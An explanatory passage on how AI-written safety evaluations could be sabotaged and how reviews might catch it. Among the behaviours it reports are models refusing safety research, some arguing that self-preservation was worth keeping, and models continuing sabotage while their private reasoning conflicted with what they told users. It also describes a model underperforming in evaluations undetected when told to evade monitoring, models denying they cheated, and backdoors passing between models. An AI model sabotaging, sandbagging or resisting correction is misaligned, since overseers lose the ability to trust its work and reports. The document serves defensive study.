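| Review | Grader faults caught | Definition faults caught | Honest mistakes caught | Deliberate flaws caught |
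|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly of the grader | 90% | 20% | 55% | 20% |
| More evenly divided | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 45% |
| Programmer or subject expert, at random | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

An easier precaution is for people to write the definition themselves, since it is short. In this example, an AI author could then tamper only with the grader, where reviewers catch 90% of faults.

Planting flaws to measure how often reviewers catch them would overestimate the detection rate here, unless whoever planted them had also looked for the weakest point.

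### The UK institute's sabotage tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an early round with Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which UK AISI published in April 2026, describes a larger round that used 297 scenarios to test pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

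The scenarios vary the purpose of the research, the work involved and whether the results could lead to the tested model being replaced. For example, a model might have to summarise experiments meant to reduce self-preservation in AI systems. In the early round, Sonnet 4.5 played the users and simulated the software, using a modified version of Anthropic's Petri. In the April round, every model had to complete its whole task without human help.

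A grader model read the transcripts and flagged possible sabotage, and people then reviewed flagged cases. Neither the early round nor the April round produced a confirmed case of a model sabotaging research unprompted. In the early round, every flag that people checked was a false alarm, usually because the model had chosen a weaker approach for a defensible reason. UK AISI also attributes the flags in the April round to grader errors.

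The April round added a test in which a model took over a task that another model had already begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning conflicted with what it told users in 65% of cases. The rate was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI does not know why they differ.

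This matters for AI-written evaluations because several models may work on one in turn, and a later model should correct a sabotaged draft. But a model that continues sabotage won't necessarily start it. UK AISI considers the relationship between continuing and starting sabotage unclear, and treats the continuation results as less direct evidence about real use.

### What the absence of sabotage can show

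All four models in the April round could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved well because they recognised a test. More realistic software can only partly fix this. Souly and colleagues found that their simulated setup looked real enough on ordinary programming tasks, but the sabotage scenarios still stood out because the stakes were so high.

Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught, or in response to a trigger the tests did not include. Each round covered a limited range of research tasks. Even if the 297 scenarios were a random sample of real work, running each once without finding sabotage would rule out only rates above about 1%. A company that gives a model 10,000 research tasks could still get up to about 100 sabotaged results.

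The grader is another weak point. Reading flagged transcripts reveals false alarms, but not sabotage that the grader missed. Souly and colleagues found the grader hard to tune because they had no confirmed cases of sabotage. Sonnet 4.5 also simulated the scenarios in which it and two other Claude models were tested, so any motive it shared with them could have affected the tests.

OpenAI has met similar difficulties with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model can deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers tell it to evade monitoring. This is evidence that Astra can do so, but not that it is inclined to. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes an OpenAI researcher who fears that Astra is already sabotaging safety tasks it doesn't like, but gives no conclusive evidence. It also quotes Apollo Research's conclusion that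 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence about its alignment, because it so often recognised the tests.

These results concern models that do research or take tests, and a model writing an evaluation has different opportunities for sabotage. The results give no reason to think that today's models routinely sabotage their work, but they don't justify ignoring the possibility in a review.

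### When a second author shares the motive

A second author helps guard against sabotage if it has no motive to produce the same false result. Suppose any given model has a 1% chance of sabotaging a deception test. The chance that two authors would both do so is 0.01% if their motives are unrelated, but still 1% if one is a copy of the other. Two copies may even choose the same weak point without communicating, because they reason alike.

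An honest second author may not expose a deliberate flaw, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. If the flaw resembles one of those mistakes, the second author may make it by accident. Choosing an author from another developer reduces the risk of a shared motive more than the risk of shared mistakes.

Copies are easy to recognise, but a model trained on another model's output is harder to judge because it may inherit more than the content of the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They threw out any reply containing anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often began to name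 owls as its favourite animal.

In that experiment, the teacher and student started from the same base model (the model before any specialised training). Cloud and colleagues thought this was necessary, but later experiments suggest that a shared base makes the effect much stronger and isn't always required. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on teachers' number sequences under different settings and counted how many came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

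| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows come from Pythia models, and the last from pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the animal. A few unrelated pairs showed large gains, one of them 61 points, so a different starting point doesn't guarantee protection. But these models are tiny by current standards. With larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

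How developers train the student also matters. Feng and colleagues trained student models on the output of a teacher model that favored cats. When training could change all of its weights, the student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% when the changes were tightly restricted. Developers therefore can't assume that restricting weight changes makes it safe to train on another model's output.

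Preferences may spread further through ordinary text than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe research in which a teacher model's preference for something, such as the United Kingdom, passed to models from other families through answers to everyday instructions, even after filters had removed references to it. Later researchers attributed this to faint traces of the preference left in the text, which people and judge models could often detect.

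Some traits that pass between models are more worrying than a love of owls. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that models can also pass on capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). However, a student with a different base model gained no ability, scoring 9.5% on a counting task compared with 9.3% for a control student.

None of these experiments shows that a motive to sabotage evaluations can pass from one model to another. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of preferences can't even distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's liking for owls from one that has acquired only the idea of owls. The experiments do give a developer a reason to ask which base model a second author came from and which models' output it was trained on, as well as which company sells it.

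Two models may also share a motive because their developer trained them in similar ways. In the UK institute's early round, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, sometimes arguing that a model's self-preservation was worth keeping. GPT-5 and the older Opus 4.1 refused much less often. Open refusal is not sabotage, but it shows that two models from one developer can share an objection that the developer's earlier model mostly lacks. In the April round, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused, so such attitudes can change quickly.

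### Why most accusations would be wrong

Suppose 1% of evaluations are sabotaged, and a review flags 80% of those as sabotage but also flags 10% of the honest ones. In a set of 10,000 evaluations, the results would be:

| | Sabotaged | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flags, or about 7.5%, are correct. The review finds most of the sabotage, but there are so many unsabotaged evaluations that even a modest rate of false alarms produces about 12 wrong flags for every correct one. If only 0.1% of evaluations were sabotaged, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

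A separate review of the flagged evaluations would reduce false alarms. If the new reviewers had the same detection and false-alarm rates and made independent errors, they would confirm 64 of the 80 correct flags and 99 of the 990 false ones. About 39% of the remaining flags would be correct, but 36 of the 100 sabotaged evaluations would go undetected. Reviewers who share misconceptions would remove fewer false alarms, because an odd but honest design choice would look suspicious to all of them.

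The assumed rates may also be optimistic. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, found that human auditors were little better than chance at telling sabotaged safety research from honest research. Pooled audits did identify more of the sabotage than single audits.

### Repairing flaws without proving intent

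A reviewer can find a real flaw in an honest evaluation and mistake it for sabotage. Many of the 990 honest evaluations may contain mistakes, and a mistake that lets a deceptive model pass is just as dangerous as a deliberate flaw with the same effect. The developer should correct both before relying on the result.

A flaw is also easier to prove than a motive. If a deceptive assistant passes the refund test, the test is too lenient. To show that the test's author intended this, a reviewer would have to rule out an oversight, and the finished test may look the same either way. A developer who waits for proof of intent would leave the flaw in place and give an advantage to authors who make sabotage look like carelessness.

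Asking an AI author whether it inserted a flaw on purpose is unlikely to settle the question. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which UK AISI questioned models that had broken the rules of cybersecurity evaluations. The models did not consistently admit it, and called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases. UK AISI adds that such cheating need not be intended to deceive, but can still make a model look more capable than it is.

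Intent still matters for deciding what else to check. An author who inserted one flaw on purpose may have inserted others, including in evaluations that reviewers have already approved, whereas an honest mistake may be isolated. If an author's flaws all favour the same verdict, that suggests intent but doesn't prove it, because honest mistakes can follow the same pattern. The corrections to FrontierMath raised every model's score, although the errors were presumably honest. It is fairer to compare the author's flaws with those that other authors make on similar evaluations.

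The developer can act on such a pattern without assigning blame. Someone other than the original author should make the repairs, preferably a person or a model built on a different base model, because an author who added the flaw on purpose could replace it with another. Reviewers should then examine the whole repaired evaluation and recheck the original author's other work, starting with the parts where they are least likely to catch flaws.
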